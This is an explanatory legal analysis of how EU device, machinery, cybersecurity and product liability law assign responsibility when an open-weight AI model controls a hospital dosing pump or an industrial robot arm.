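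The TÜV-Verband has a commercial interest, since its members sell testing and some of them are notified bodies. Its objection is still serious, because the reform would move AI safety into device law while making that law's independent checks less frequent. Several member states had similar doubts in June about the combined effect of the simplifications. The TÜV-Verband would prefer to give lighter testing and lower fees to manufacturers with a proven safety record, instead of reducing checks for everyone.

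The Commission did not prepare an impact assessment, which would normally compare a proposal with its alternatives. It considered one unnecessary because it saw no viable alternatives to its simplification measures. It estimates that the quantifiable measures in the whole reform would save more than €3 billion a year, but that total does not show whether removing the AI duties is worth the loss of protection.

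### What the move would change for open models

The change would mostly affect the pump maker and the hospital, because the model developer's duties don't depend on which products use its model.

| Duty under the AI Act | Devices in Section A, from August 2028 | Devices in Section B |
|---|---|---|
| Data, logging, oversight and accuracy requirements for the pump's AI | Apply directly | Apply only as far as the Commission writes them into device law |
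| Written agreement between the pump maker and its suppliers | Applies, though lawyers may dispute whether it covers a developer with no contract | Stops applying |
| The hospital's duties to oversee and monitor the pump and keep its logs | Apply | Stop applying |
| The pump maker's reports of fundamental rights breaches | Apply | Stop applying |
| The developer's duties under Article 53 | Apply, with the open-source exemption | Still apply, with the same exemption |

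Removing the requirement for a supplier agreement would probably make little practical difference to patients, since authorities were unlikely to enforce it against the developer anyway. It would help the pump maker, which could no longer be in breach because a developer it has no relationship with didn't sign. But the maker would also lose its best legal argument for asking the developer for help, and device law offers no substitute.

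Developers outside the open-source exemption would still have to give information to companies that build on their models. But Article 53 partly ties this information to what those companies need to meet their own obligations under the AI Act. Once the pump maker had hardly any such obligations, a developer could argue that it need not help with a risk analysis under device law.

Losing the hospital's duties under the Act matters more. Device law requires member states to encourage hospitals to report serious incidents, but it has no general equivalent of the Act's rules on staffing, monitoring and keeping logs. National laws, which differ between countries, may fill some of this gap. In case A, a hospital could delete the pump's logs a month after the overdose without breaching the AI Act, leaving the patient with less evidence of what went wrong.

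The reform would also let a hospital transfer a device it had built for its own patients if public health or patient safety justified doing so. A dosing pump that one hospital built on an open model could then reach patients in a second hospital, still without any notified body having examined it.

### What device law would have to add

The Commission could use its own powers to fill part of the gap. It could require every AI-enabled pump to record its inputs, the model's raw answers and the delivered doses. It could also write a clearer data rule than the AI Act's, specifying what evidence is enough when the maker can't see a downloaded model's original training data. That evidence might include a record of the model's origin, tests on realistic dosing cases and a dose limit outside the model's control. A clearer data rule would be an advantage of putting the AI requirements in device law.

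New duties for hospitals and model developers would probably need a vote by Parliament and the Council, because the Commission's powers to set safety requirements and common specifications mainly concern devices and their manufacturers. Legislators would have to add rules on how hospitals use AI-enabled devices and how long they keep the logs.

Some manufacturers sell a device under their own name that another company designed and built. The Commission's proposal aims to clarify their responsibility for obtaining the parts of the technical file that the other company holds. This would not help the pump maker, because the developer of a general-purpose model has not designed a device. Legislators could give manufacturers a right to safety information about any model that controls treatment. Alternatively, they could narrow the open-source exemption in Article 53, but this would affect every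 open developer, including those whose models are never used in hospitals.

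## Who is responsible when an open model controls industrial machinery?

The installer in case B answers to regulators for the whole robot installation, even though one company made the arm and another trained the model. The installer is in a similar position to the pump maker, but most machine builders certify their own products without an outside assessor. Machinery has also moved to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, while legislators are still debating that move for medical devices.

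The main EU law on industrial machinery is the Machinery Directive of 2006, which has no rules written for AI. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces it from 20 January 2027. *The new European Machinery Regulation*, from Germany's federal institute for occupational safety (BAuA), gives the same date.

### Who counts as the manufacturer

As in medical device law, the manufacturer is whoever markets the product under their own name. The Machinery Regulation adds that a company that builds a machine for its own use is also a manufacturer and must meet the same requirements before it starts the machine.

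A bare robot arm is usually "partly completed machinery", because it can't do a specific job until someone adds a gripper, a program and a workstation. Its maker supplies assembly instructions and signs a declaration that covers only the requirements relevant to the arm. The installer then turns the arm into a machine with a specific task, such as loading parts into a press. The installer must assess the risks of the whole installation, compile the technical file, sign the EU declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. If the factory's own engineers did this work, the factory would be both manufacturer and employer.

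A machine counts as complete if it lacks only the software for a task its maker foresaw. The maker of a finished loading station therefore remains its manufacturer if the customer just uploads the intended program. That rule is unlikely to cover an open model that the installer found online.

The model developer is normally not a manufacturer, because model weights that control a robot arm are neither machinery nor a related product covered by the regulation. However, the regulation covers software that a company supplies separately to perform a safety function, such as stopping a machine when someone approaches. As with devices, this includes free software if the supply is part of a commercial activity. A company could therefore become a manufacturer if it published an open model for detecting people near robots and recommended using it to stop the robots.

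### When changing the model makes someone a manufacturer

A factory that later replaces the model becomes a manufacturer if the replacement is a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it requires new protection. That protection must be either guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Both software and hardware changes can qualify.

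Suppose the factory loads new weights so that the arm can pick from a second conveyor, and the arm now swings across a walkway. If the walkway needs a new laser scanner connected to the safety controller, the factory has made a substantial modification. It must reassess the affected machine and declare, on its sole responsibility, that the machine complies. If the original fence and scanner already protect people everywhere the arm can reach, loading the weights probably isn't a substantial modification.

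This test is narrower than the one in medical device law, where a change that may affect compliance can be enough. Importers and distributors of machinery face a test closer to the medical one. A dealer that swaps the model before delivery becomes a manufacturer if the change might affect compliance, even if the machine needs no new guards.

### Does a frozen model have "self-evolving behaviour"?

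For most machines, including most robot installations, the manufacturer carries out the conformity assessment itself. A notified body must take part if a machine relies on a system "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" to ensure a safety function, but it assesses only that system. If a supplier has had an AI safety component certified separately, the installer doesn't need a second certificate just for installing it.

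The regulation does not define "self-evolving". An arm that retrained itself overnight on the day's camera images would clearly qualify. The open model in case B has fixed weights, and whether it qualifies is disputed.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, takes the broad view that a model's behaviour evolved during training, so freezing it before sale makes no difference. It lists systems that will probably need the stricter assessment, including those that adapt foundation models to a new task, as the installer did. Intertek sells such assessments, so it has a commercial interest in this reading.

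TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture of German testing companies, takes the narrow view in *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026). It concludes that the regulation's AI provisions do not cover fully trained systems, which it considers especially important in practice. It also has an interest, because it was arguing that machinery should stay directly under the AI Act.

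The recitals of the European Union regulation give each side some support. They exclude software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen model can't learn, but nobody programmed it in the ordinary sense, and a vision-language-action model can respond to instructions that its developer never listed. The recitals also cite opacity and dependence on data as reasons for outside assessment, and frozen models have both problems too. In *Regulierte Intelligenz*, a presentation for the German machinery association VDMA, Gorenflos López (2025) notes that many gradations are conceivable between the recital's two extremes.

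The narrow reading fits the wording better, because "self-evolving" most naturally describes something that keeps changing. The regulation's technical requirements also refer to a machine's "learning phase" and to the intended evolution of its behaviour after sale. But the broad reading better fits the reasons for the rule, so an installer that wants to use a frozen model as a safety device should ask a notified body before building it.

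The European Commission is preparing a guide that may settle the matter in practice, though it won't bind courts. By 11 November 2026 the Commission had released four chapters, none on AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The Commission guide's editorial group had not yet fully approved its draft on that subject.

The dispute doesn't affect an installation where the model only steers the arm and something else keeps people safe. On either reading, this rule requires a notified body to assess a machine-learning system only if the system ensures a safety function.

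### What the move to Section B changed

When the European Union moved machinery to Section B in July 2026, through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus), it required the Commission to add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must do this through delegated acts, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The rules for machines with AI change in three steps:

- **Until 19 January 2027**, the Machinery Directive applies.
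- **From 20 January 2027**, the Machinery Regulation applies, including its provisions on self-evolving behaviour.
- **By 2 August 2028**, the new AI requirements must apply as part of the Machinery Regulation.

The delegated acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements on data, logging, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring after sale and serious incident reports. This is firmer than the Commission's proposal for medical devices, under which the Commission "may" add AI requirements. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 what the Digital Omnibus on AI changes*, EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace risks, expects manufacturers to need one conformity assessment instead of two, but warns that the real effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

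In March 2026, TÜV AI.Lab predicted that Parliament's plan to move product laws out of Section A would leave a regulatory gap of five to ten years. That plan did not oblige anyone to write replacement rules. The law that Parliament and the Council adopted for machinery gives the Commission a deadline for writing them, and the AI Act's own requirements would not have applied to machines before August 2028 anyway. There will be a gap only if the Commission misses its deadline or the new requirements are weaker than the AI Act's.

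The delegated acts might still not cover the machine in case B. They apply only to high-risk AI, and whether AI counts as high-risk depends partly on whether the product needs outside assessment. If frozen models fall outside "self-evolving behaviour", many AI-controlled machines could be exempt from both the outside assessment and the new AI requirements. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI interpret the outside-assessment condition broadly, so this isn't certain.

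The list of provisions that the delegated acts must reflect also omits the AI Act's requirement for a written agreement with suppliers and its duties for deployers. The installer therefore can't use the agreement rule to ask the model developer for help. The developer may not have any duties to the installer under the Act's rules for general-purpose models either, because the Commission's test is based on whether a model generates language, images or video, and a model that produces robot movements might not meet it.

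Until AI standards written for machinery are available, manufacturers can show that they comply by following standards developed under the AI Act, once the EU has formally referenced them. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), of Taylor Wessing, advise that manufacturers must still assess risks when such standards are missing. To avoid liability, they recommend that manufacturers work from current technical standards and also consider the state of science and technology.

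### Why a general model can't easily perform a safety function

Functional safety is the part of engineering that covers protection dependent on a working control system, such as a scanner that stops an arm. IEC 61508, the general international standard, grades these safety functions by safety integrity level. ISO 13849, which is specific to machinery, uses performance levels from a to e. Each level limits how often a function may fail dangerously. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025, requires many of a robot's safety functions to meet performance level d, which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

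For a scanner and its safety controller, engineers can calculate the rate of dangerous failures from failure data on the parts, any duplicate circuits and the share of faults the system detects in itself. No comparable data exists for a downloaded model, so the installer would have to measure its failure rate by testing. Even if the model never failed dangerously, the installer would need about 3 million hours of operation to be 95% confident that it met the limit. That is 342 years for one arm running day and night, or nearly three and a half years for 100 arms, and the installer would have to start again if the weights changed.

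The result would also hold only for conditions like those in the test. A relay wears out at a fairly predictable rate, but a model's errors depend on what the camera sees. A model might reliably recognise workers in blue overalls but often miss someone carrying a shiny metal sheet.

Code does not wear out, so the standards don't assign ordinary software a failure rate. Instead, IEC 61508 controls programming errors by prescribing how engineers specify, write, review and test software. This doesn't help the installer much, because the installer had no control over how the developer trained the model. *Sichere Maschinen* (2021), published by the German occupational safety and standards commission KAN, argues that a manufacturer must be able to assess the risks of its product, but that designers of neural networks often can't explain why a system behaved as it did, even afterwards.

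Standards bodies are trying to close this gap. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) classifies AI by how far existing safety methods apply to it and by whether it can affect a safety function, and describes using conventional systems to supervise AI. The report sets no requirements, but ISO and IEC have been developing a more detailed specification, TS 22440. For now, an installer has no routine way to certify a downloaded general-purpose model as a worker's only protection from a robot arm.

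### Letting the model steer and another system stop the arm

Designers usually keep the model out of the safety function. The model chooses a robot arm's movements, while a separate safety controller running fixed code limits the arm's speed, force and working area. If the arm exceeds a limit or a scanner detects someone too close, the controller stops the arm regardless of the model's commands.

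The installer has to calculate how close a person can get before the scanner must stop the arm, and this calculation doesn't depend on the model. Suppose the system takes 0.1 seconds to react and the arm, moving at one metre per second, needs another 0.4 seconds to stop. In that half-second, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres and the arm travels about 0.3 metres towards them. The scanner must therefore trigger the stop when they are at least 1.1 metres apart, plus a margin for measurement error.

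The Machinery Regulation also favours this design. Manufacturers must build control systems so that logic errors do not lead to dangerous situations, whether or not the machine is self-evolving. Although an installer can't show that a general model never makes a dangerous error, it can show that the arm stops when one occurs.

Using a separate safety system to stop a robot arm places more responsibility on the installer. The installer selects the scanner, sets the limits and tests the stopping distance, so it has to expect wrong movements from the model and make them harmless. After an accident, the installer can't easily blame the model's weights, because an investigator will ask why the safety system didn't stop the arm.

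A safety controller can't prevent every dangerous action, because it doesn't take the task into account. The model could open the gripper in mid-swing and throw a metal part while the arm stays within its permitted speed and area. To guard against this, the installer needs a solid barrier or a gripper that the safety controller can keep closed. If people work right beside the arm, a low force limit may make contact with the bare arm tolerable, but not contact with a sharp part in its gripper.

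### Cybersecurity and open-source components

The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely, protect that software from corruption and collect evidence of changes to it. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements, adds duties for the installer as the manufacturer. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). If the installer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

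Most of the Act's other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. The installer must then check the components it takes from others, including open-source ones, and keep a list of the product's software components. It must also handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. If it finds a vulnerability in an open-source component, it must tell whoever maintains the component and share any fix it has developed. Medical device law has no express duty to warn a model's developer.

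The Act has lighter rules for open-source stewards. These are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use but are not its manufacturers. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities and, if it helps develop the software, report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Authorities can't fine a steward for breaking these rules. People who publish open-source software without making money from it generally don't have a manufacturer's duties.

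It is unclear how the Act's definition of a steward applies to model developers. The Act defines software as computer code, but model weights are numbers that code reads. A foundation that maintains the control program around an open robot model fits the definition more easily than a laboratory that posts a weights file and never updates it.

The Act is also limited to security, so it could cover a hidden trigger that lets an attacker take control of the arm, but not a model that misjudges distances. It excludes products covered by the Medical Device Regulation, so the pump maker in case A has to follow the security requirements in device law instead.

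### The factory's duties as an employer

A factory remains responsible for its workers' safety after it buys a machine with a CE mark. Under the EU's 1989 Framework Directive on health and safety at work, employers must protect workers in every aspect of their work. They must assess risks, prevent them where possible, and inform, train and consult their staff. They keep this responsibility even if they hire an outside safety expert. A 2009 directive on work equipment adds that employers must choose equipment suited to the job, maintain it and, where safety depends on how it is installed, have a competent person inspect it before first use.

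The factory therefore doesn't have to test the model, but it should ask the installer what happens when the model makes a mistake. It must also watch how people use the arm. If workers keep stepping over a barrier to free jammed parts, or a supervisor switches off a scanner because it stops the line too often, the factory has to act.

According to Gorenflos López, the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI to inform employees before the system is used at work. Workers would have gained this protection for AI in machinery, but the move to Section B removed it. They must instead rely on general safety law and national rules on consultation.

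An injured worker's right to sue the employer depends on national law. In Germany, for example, statutory accident insurance generally replaces such claims unless the employer caused the injury intentionally. Under EU product liability law, the worker can separately seek compensation from the manufacturer.

### Why injured US workers sue suppliers

In the United States, workers' compensation usually pays an injured employee's medical costs and part of their lost wages, often about two-thirds, without requiring proof of fault. In exchange, the employee generally can't sue the employer. State laws make exceptions, such as when an employer injured someone deliberately or failed to buy the required insurance.

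These payments don't cover pain and suffering, and they may replace only a fraction of what a seriously injured worker loses. But workers can sue other companies that contributed to the accident. An American worker in case B could therefore sue the installer, the maker of the arm and perhaps the model developer, although US law on component suppliers limits claims against the developer. The employer's insurer can often recover its payments from any damages the worker wins.

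A supplier can be sued over an accident that the employer largely caused. If the factory switched off the scanner, the installer will point this out, but the factory usually won't be a defendant. States differ on whether a jury may reduce the supplier's share of liability because of the employer's fault.

If the factory built the installation itself, the worker usually still can't sue the factory, because most states don't let employees sue their employer as a manufacturer. That leaves no outside installer to sue, so the arm's maker and the model developer are more likely targets.

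### The injury in case B

Suppose the installer hands over the installation in February 2027, and in March the arm strikes a worker who has walked up to it. The model is frozen and only steers the arm. The scanner works, but the installer set it to stop the arm at 0.8 metres, allowing for the worker's walking speed but forgetting that the arm also keeps moving.

The installer is responsible under machinery law, even if no one can explain the movement the model caused. The installer must immediately correct, withdraw or recall the installation, as appropriate, and inform the national authority of the risk. Unlike medical device law, the machinery regulation sets no deadline in days for reporting accidents. Labour inspectors can separately examine whether the factory assessed the risk and trained its staff.

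Other findings would change who is responsible:

| What investigators find | Who answers for it under EU safety law |
|---|---|
| The arm's built-in speed limit failed | The arm's maker, for the part it declared safe, and the installer, for the whole machine |
| Staff had switched off the scanner | The factory, as employer, and the installer too if the scanner was easy to bypass |
| The factory had loaded new weights that sent the arm beyond the protected area | The factory, as employer, and also as manufacturer if this was a substantial modification |
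| The installer relied on the model to detect people, and it missed the worker | The installer, and the developer too if it supplied the model commercially for that safety function |

The worker may struggle to find out what the model did. Control systems must keep a log of safety software versions for five years, but this might not cover a model that only steers the machine. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must record data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems and keep it for one year. A frozen model may fall outside that rule, and a model with no safety function probably would. Where the logs exist, the regulation requires them only so the manufacturer can prove compliance to an authority. It gives the injured worker no right to see them.

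## Whom can an injured person sue under EU product liability law?

An injured person in the EU can claim compensation from the company that made a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. In case A, that company is the pump maker, which is liable for the downloaded model as if it had trained the model itself. The patient may also be able to sue the model developer, but that depends partly on an exemption for open-source software that no court has interpreted yet.

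The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets the rules for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made that date one day earlier than first published. Older products are still covered by the 1985 directive that the new one replaces. Clifford Chance's *AI-enabled medical devices* (2026) describes product liability as the main basis for claims over these devices, since the EU has no special regime for health products and the Commission withdrew its proposal for separate AI liability rules.

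### What the directive covers

The directive treats software as a product, whether it is stored on a device or runs on someone else's server. Only people, not companies, can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use for work. Property used only for work is excluded, so the factory in case B could not claim for a press the arm wrecked, but the worker could claim for a broken shoulder. An insurer that pays for a patient's treatment may take over the patient's claim.

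The patient has three years to sue, starting when they know or should know about the harm, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product first went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

The start date complicates claims over open models, because a pump sold in 2027 falls under the new rules but the model inside it may be older. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and the directive defines "placing on the market" as the first time a product is supplied in the EU. If the model is a single product, the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software, would govern a claim against OpenAI. A patient could argue that every download is a new product, as every pump is, or that the claim concerns a component of a pump sold in 2027, but the directive doesn't settle the question.

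### When is a pump defective?

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect, judged by what the public at large may expect rather than what this patient expected. A court looks at all the circumstances, including the design, the instructions, the foreseeable uses, the needs of the intended users and any recall. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a lapse of concentration. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a statement in the manual that the AI sometimes gets doses wrong would not help the pump maker.

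The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), a paper by legal scholars, mostly concerns chatbots and social media but also covers medical AI. It suggests that courts can judge software by how it behaves, so an injured person need not find the faulty code or show that better code was possible. According to the paper, however, harm alone doesn't prove a defect, because some software errors are unavoidable. National courts will have to decide, for example, whether people can expect a system that examines tissue for cancer to make no mistakes. Lawyers still disagree about whether a court may weigh a product's benefits against its risks.

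A pump is easy to call defective if it delivers ten times the right dose of morphine, but much harder if it gives an unusually sensitive patient a dose that a careful doctor might also have chosen.

The public can expect an especially high level of safety from life-sustaining devices. A court may find such a device defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. All pumps with the same software version run identical model weights, so proof of a dosing fault in one pump might be enough for patients injured by any of the others.

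### Why the pump maker is liable for the model

Article 8 makes a manufacturer liable for its product, including any defective component that it built in or allowed someone else to build in. A component can be any item, "whether tangible or intangible", so the pump maker can't avoid liability by arguing that weights are only numbers. Nor can it avoid liability because the model was free. Recital 15 describes a nearly identical case, in which a manufacturer builds non-commercial open-source software into a commercial product. The manufacturer can be liable for defects in that software, but the software's developer can't.

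The patient therefore doesn't need to find out where the fault began. A pump that gives a tenfold overdose is defective whether the error came from the original training, the fine-tuning or a mix-up of units. Comparing the original model with the fine-tuned one matters only if the patient sues the developer, or if the pump maker wants the developer to share the cost.

The manufacturer of a defective component is also liable if the component made the finished product defective. A claim against the model developer would rest on this rule. The patient would have to show that the model itself was defective, and the claim would fail if the open-source exemption applied.

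### Are weights software?

Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software from the directive if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It is unclear how each part of this exclusion applies to an open-weight model, including whether weights count as software.

The directive doesn't define software, and the European Law Institute describes this omission as a conscious choice. Recital 13 lists AI systems as an example of software but excludes information, such as the content of an e-book or "the mere source code of software".

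A developer could argue that weights are information because they are a list of numbers that does nothing until a program loads it, just as source code does nothing until someone turns it into a working program. The recital mentions AI systems, which the AI Act distinguishes from models, and the Cyber Resilience Act defines software as computer code. The directive also expressly lists digital manufacturing files, which control machines such as 3D printers, as products. Listing them would have been largely unnecessary if every file that could control a machine were already software.

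The patient could answer that weights resemble a working program more than its source code, because they are the finished result of training, their only purpose is to make a computer behave in a certain way, and nobody reads them to learn something. Recital 13 also notes that software can cause damage "through its execution", which is how a dosing model would hurt someone.

The European Law Institute distinguishes content that a system only displays from content that it generates. In its example, a social media user posts a home remedy for a skin disease and types eight hours instead of eight minutes. The platform is not liable for the mistake as a manufacturer if it only displays the post, but it is liable if its own AI writes a remedy with the wrong time. A dose that a model calculates is generated content.

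The argument that weights are software seems stronger, especially if the developer publishes them with the program that runs them. But even if the patient won this point, the developer could invoke the open-source exemption. That exemption covers only software, so the developer would be worst off if a court decided that weights are a component but not software. The weakness in that reading is that the directive defines a manufacturer as someone who makes a product, so a component that isn't a product may have no manufacturer to sue.

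### Does the licence count as free and open-source?

Recital 14 describes free and open-source software as having openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the software. The Apache 2.0 licence gives these freedoms over the weights. But if the developer keeps the training data and code secret, nobody else can rebuild the model or study how it learned. On a strict reading of the recital, very few open-weight models would qualify as free and open-source software.

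Developers can reply that people adapt a model by changing its weights. The pump maker fine-tunes them directly and doesn't need the original data. The AI Act's open-source test doesn't require developers to publish that data either, and a court might prefer to interpret the two laws the same way. However, the directive's exemption takes away someone an injured person could have sued, while the AI Act's mainly spares developers paperwork. That is a good reason to interpret the directive's exemption more narrowly.

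Limits on use are harder to reconcile with the exemption. A licence that forbids medical use doesn't let people run the model as they wish, and one that excludes very large companies doesn't make these freedoms available to "anyone". A developer could therefore lose the exemption because of a clause it added to protect itself. The developer could argue that a narrow safety restriction doesn't hamper research or innovation, which the exemption is meant to protect, but recital 14 makes no exception for safety clauses.

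### Is a free release by a company commercial?

Large developers often give weights away and make money from related products such as chips, cloud computing or paid access to the same model. Under recital 14, supplying software is commercial if the supplier charges a price, or takes personal data for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Non-profit organisations are normally outside the directive. Posting software on an open repository doesn't count as putting it on the market "unless that occurs in the course of a commercial activity". This wording doesn't specify what makes a company's free release commercial.

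The developer's best argument is that recital 14 mentions only prices and personal data. If any benefit to the business were enough to rule out the exemption, hardly any company's software could qualify. A draft of Germany's new act similarly exempted open-source software if the supplier asked for neither a price nor personal data for wider purposes.

The patient can cite the definition of market supply, which includes products given away in the course of a commercial activity. Recital 26 gives the example of free products in a sponsoring campaign. A chip company that publishes a robot model to sell more chips does something similar.

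The European Court of Justice's ruling in *Veedfald* (2001) also supports the injured patient's claim. A public hospital had made a product for its own patients, and the court held that this was an economic activity even though the patients paid nothing. It also held that exemptions from liability must be interpreted strictly. But the court was interpreting the defences in the 1985 directive, whereas the open-source exemption limits what the new directive covers, so a court might not treat it the same way.

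No court has ruled on any of these questions for AI models. A university group that posts a model alongside a research paper will probably be exempt from product liability. A company that sells access to the same weights probably won't be, even if it qualifies for the AI Act's exemption, which allows paid extras. The outcome is much harder to predict for a start-up that gives away its first model before it has anything to sell.

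### The developer's defences

A developer that can't use the exemption is liable only if its model was defective. What people can expect from a general-purpose model depends on its foreseeable uses and on how the developer presents it. An occasional wrong morphine dose may not make the model defective if the developer offers it for writing and coding, but it probably does if the developer recommends the model for calculating doses.

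Even if the model was defective, the developer can use the defence in Article 11(1)(f). Under it, a component's manufacturer escapes liability by proving that the defect in the finished product is attributable to that product's design or to instructions from the product's manufacturer. The pump maker gave the developer no instructions, so in case A the developer can rely only on the pump's design. It would argue that language models are known to make mistakes, and that the pump was dangerous because its maker let a language model set doses without a fixed maximum.

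The patient would answer that the pump would not have needed a dose ceiling if the model hadn't learned a wrong conversion. The directive doesn't make clear whether the defence succeeds when a bad design and a bad component both contributed. The developer has to prove the defence, and the Court of Justice has interpreted defences strictly, so showing that a better pump would have caught the error may not be enough. The defence is weaker still if the dose was only 50% too high, because a sensible ceiling might not have stopped it. The developer would then have to argue that using a language model for dosing was itself the mistake.

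The defence fits case B much better. The installer set the scanner so that it stopped the arm too late, and the same accident could have happened with an ordinary robot program.

The developer can also escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the model. If the original weights give the right dose and only the fine-tuned version gives the wrong one, this defence should succeed. A developer therefore has good reason to keep a copy of every version it publishes.

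Both companies might claim that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so the pump maker can't rely on its own ignorance of how the model was trained. They would also struggle to argue that wrong doses were undiscoverable, because researchers have known for years that language models produce made-up figures. Countries can restrict this defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Finland's draft law leaves it out, while Germany keeps it.

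### Liability for updates and missing updates

A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that arises only after sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software still within its control. A manufacturer keeps control of a product as long as it can send updates to it. If the pump maker installs a new model in 2029 that doubles some doses, it is liable even though the pumps left the factory in 2027.

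The pump maker is also liable if a pump is defective because it lacks an update needed to keep it safe. The maker is not liable merely because a better model exists, or if it supplied the update and the hospital failed to install it. If device law makes the maker wait for approval of a replacement model, this liability gives it a strong reason to take faster precautions, such as lowering the dose ceiling.

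The developer of an open-weight model is less likely to be liable under this rule, because the pump maker decides whether to install a new version. A developer that runs its model on its own servers keeps control of the model and could be liable for faults it introduces later. Publishing the weights therefore probably reduces a developer's liability.

### How the patient can get evidence

The patient has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. Under Article 9, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence once the patient has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees a document. It can also require the evidence to be easy to understand, so the pump maker might have to produce a table of inputs, model answers and delivered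 doses instead of raw logs.

The duty to disclose evidence applies only to the defendant. A patient who sues only the pump maker can ask for its test results and fine-tuning data, but cannot use the directive to get training records from the model's developer. The patient could also sue a commercial developer and request its records. If the developer is exempt, the patient has to rely on national rules about evidence from third parties.

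### When a court presumes a defect

Article 10 requires courts to presume that a product is defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the harm. Breathing failure, for example, is a typical result of too much morphine.

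Another presumption applies when a patient would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the harm, particularly because of technical complexity. The patient then has to show only that the defect or the link is likely. Recital 48 mentions innovative medical devices and machine learning as possible sources of complexity, and the patient doesn't have to explain how the AI works. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of all 27 member states, notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals may make this presumption easier to use, which might conflict with the directive.

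The defendant can rebut all these presumptions. For instance, the pump maker could produce logs showing that the pump delivered the dose the doctor ordered.

The European Law Institute points out that the presumption about obvious malfunctions requires some idea of what the product should never do. For example, a pump should never give ten times the right dose when the nurse has entered the correct data. If the dose were only 20% too high, the patient would probably need the presumption for difficult cases instead.

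Under recital 46 of the Product Liability Directive, a product that lacks legally required logging counts as breaching a safety requirement. If medical devices move to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I before device law has its own logging rule, a patient whose pump kept no logs could lose the presumption that the pump was defective.

The presumptions are less useful against the developer. Even if a court presumes that the pump is defective, the fault could be in its sensors, its ordinary software or the fine-tuning. The patient would still need to show that the original model was at least likely to be defective.

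### When the hospital is the manufacturer

A hospital that uses a pump someone else made is not liable for the pump's defects under this directive. In one of the European Law Institute's examples, a hospital uses a company's AI system to detect cancer. The system wrongly classifies a patient's tissue as cancer-free, and the patient dies after delayed treatment. The system counts as a product in assessing the company's liability, but the hospital provides a service when it interprets the result. A claim that the hospital was negligent would fall under national law.

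The position changes if the hospital made the product itself. In 1990, Henning Veedfald was due to receive a kidney from his brother at Skejby hospital in Denmark. Staff flushed the kidney with a fluid made in the dispensary of another hospital that belonged to the same county. The fluid was defective, an artery became blocked, and the surgeons could not use the kidney. The county refused to pay, arguing that the fluid had never left its hospitals and that they were entirely publicly funded.

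The European Court of Justice rejected both arguments. It held that the fluid had been put into circulation because patients had to enter the hospital to receive treatment, so it made no difference whether the hospital had made the fluid or bought it. The court also held that public funding did not make the hospital's work charitable.

The new directive supports the same result because its definition of manufacturer includes people who make a product for their own use. A hospital that builds its own dosing pump around an open model can avoid assessment by a notified body, but it is strictly liable if the pump is defective. A hospital that replaces the weights in a purchased pump also becomes liable as a manufacturer if the replacement is a substantial modification, though not for damage from parts it didn't affect.

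The institute is less sure that *Veedfald* covers software that is closely tied to a service. If a hospital fine-tunes an open model to suggest diagnoses, which doctors then check, a court might treat the whole arrangement as medical care and require proof of negligence. The pump is a clearer case because it delivers the drug into the patient's vein.

### Who answers for a model from the United States or China?

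When the directive entered into force in December 2024, EUbusiness reported that people harmed by foreign products would always have a company in the EU to claim from. That would be true of the pump even if its maker were in China, because the importer and the maker's authorised representative in the EU would also be liable. If there were neither, the patient could claim from a fulfilment service provider, a company that stores, packs or ships goods for others. A distributor becomes liable only if the patient can't identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month.

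These rules fit a downloaded model poorly because it isn't stored in or shipped from a warehouse. An importer is whoever places a foreign product on the EU market, but a developer that offers downloads to Europeans has arguably done that itself, so there may be no separate importer to sue. A court could treat the pump maker as the model's importer, but this wouldn't help the patient, who can already sue the pump maker.

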